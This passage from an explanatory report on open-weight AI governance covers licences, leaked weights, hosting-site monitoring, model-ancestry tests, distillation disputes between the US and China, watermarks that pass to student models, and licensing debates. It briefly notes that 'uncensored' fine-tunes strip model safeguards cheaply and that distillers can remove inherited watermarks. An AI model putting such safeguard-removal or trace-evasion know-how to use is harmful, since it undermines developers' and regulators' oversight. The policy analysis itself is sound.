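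Some open-weight licences impose very few conditions. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model under the MIT licence. Both are standard software licences that mainly require people to keep the copyright and licence notices when they pass the model on.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 is stricter. Anyone who distributes the model must include a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". Users must follow a policy that bans many harmful uses. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse.

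How well such terms work depends on whether anyone can see a breach. Anyone can see that a notice is missing from a public website, but a banned use on a private computer is hidden, and the model works just as well for someone who ignores the licence.

Even visible licence terms often get lost when a model is reused. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced licences from models on Hugging Face, the largest model-hosting site, to the software projects that used them. In 35.5 per cent of cases, the project dropped restrictive terms by issuing its work under a more permissive licence. Many of the developers may not have read the terms, but anyone who relied on the new licence would not know the restrictions existed.

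Access rules have also failed. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies or download tools, but it could not recall copies people had already made. It released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

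No court precedent has established whether restrictive open-weight licences are enforceable, as noted in the section on watermarks. The best-known breaches have embarrassed those responsible but have not led to damages. For example, the makers of Llama 3-V withdrew their copy of a Chinese model.

### What monitoring can see

A hosting site can see who uploads a model, how the uploader describes it and how often people download it, but not what they do with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the 2026 review cited earlier, reports that sites like Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break the sites' rules.

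Some of these models are shared openly. The review counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and it links to a Hugging Face search for "uncensored" models. Uploading one may not break the developer's licence, since a licence like Apache 2.0 allows any modification. The review says that removing safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when a model resists thousands of steps of further training.

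A site could test each upload to see which known model it came from. The review considers this desirable across a whole platform but not yet practical, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose a site receives 1,000 new models a day and compares each with 1,000 possible parents, making a million comparisons a day. At 30 seconds each, the upper limit for the fast method described in the section on watermarks, this would require about 350 graphics cards running continuously. If the test wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 10,000, it would also produce about 100 false matches a day. Checking only the most popular parents would require far fewer comparisons but would miss models derived from other parents.

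Ancestry tests face obstacles besides computing power. According to the review, they have mostly assumed a single parent, although many developers now merge several models. They also handle models of different designs poorly, and someone trying to hide a model's origin could make the task harder. Tests on the hosting site cannot find private copies, because those are never uploaded there.

Developers have done little to help, at least in public. The review examined the documentation of the ten most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. None of it mentioned watermarks, other ways to trace a model, or releasing a model in stages to watch for problems before publishing the weights. Some developers may use such methods without disclosing them, and one that had planted a secret mark would have a reason not to disclose it.

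### Distillation

A rival that cannot get a model's weights can still copy some of its abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's answers. Suppose it collects a million answers of 2,000 tokens each at $10 per million tokens. That would cost $20,000, less than one of the smuggled chips described earlier. A campaign a hundred times larger would cost $2 million, still far less than training a leading model from scratch. The rival also needs a capable model of its own to train, so distillation is a shortcut that only partly substitutes for having the weights.

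Controls on weights do not stop distillation, because it does not require transferring the weights. The American rule of 2025 did not restrict ordinary API access, and China's draft would not either. In most cases the provider's access rules are the only barrier. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models, but distillation is not illegal in itself.

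Distillation has become a dispute between governments. In a September 2026 advisory, three American security agencies named six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, that they said were distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Chinese officials had already defended the practice in talks that July, reportedly calling it a standard technique. Developers everywhere do distil their own large models into smaller ones, but that does not answer the complaint that the Chinese companies broke the terms of service.

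How much China's developers owe to distillation is harder to say. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two unnamed people who know the Chinese developers said it was one cause among several. Cutting off suspicious customers should slow Chinese progress noticeably if the official is right, but less so if the other two are.

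### Marks that pass to the student

A provider might at least detect distillation afterwards if its model's answers carried a hidden signal that the student model picked up. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), by Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, showed that this can happen. They trained student models on text from a model whose watermark slightly favoured certain words, and the students acquired a weak version of the same preference. With access to a student's weights, the researchers could detect the signal even when only 5 per cent of its training text was watermarked. Such a result would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

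The MarkTune watermark described earlier also passed to a student model, but that student had the same design and size as its teacher, and a rival's model usually would not.

A mark that a student model inherits through distillation is no harder to remove than other tracing marks. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that the student's maker could remove the mark while keeping what the student had learned. Like a mark in the weights, an inherited mark would mainly catch copiers who did not expect it.

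A student model might also test positive even if its developer never queried the marked model. People post AI-written text all over the internet, and developers collect training data there. If 5 per cent of a student's training text is enough to leave a trace, public pages might supply that much. The provider would need other evidence, such as records of unusual customers, before accusing anyone.

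### The dispute over licensing

The American bureau defended its 2025 rule on security grounds, arguing that advanced models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. China's commerce ministry gives a similar reason for its draft, which warns of the danger of non-state groups obtaining AI that writes malicious code.

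Some researchers have proposed licensing at home as well as at the border. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, suggested that governments consider requiring a licence to develop or deploy the most capable models. Developers would have to assess the dangers and let outsiders examine the model before release. The proposal has a clear advantage over the other measures in this section because it applies before the first copy gets out.

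Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, replied to that paper in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that licensing would concentrate power, because a few companies and governments would have full use of the best models while everyone else got a restricted version. The review of open-weight models, many of whose contributors work on AI safety, also counts decentralisation of power as a benefit of openness. It adds that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. A licence that prevented such releases would also prevent some of the research that regulators need.

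These objections apply to a licence for publishing weights, but much less to the American rule of 2025, which did not regulate publication. The Trump administration opposed that rule for other reasons, saying it would stifle American innovation and damage relations with the countries it restricted.

Models from countries without a licensing law are a problem for both kinds of licence. Park makes this complaint about a voluntary American testing scheme from August 2026 in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*. Closed developers accept a 30-day federal review, while open-weight models, including Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's and Kimi K3, reach users without one. The 2026 review cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that is right, a licence for closed weights mainly delays access. A foreign buyer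 refused a model today could download one of similar ability within about a year, unless the country that produced it had also restricted publication.
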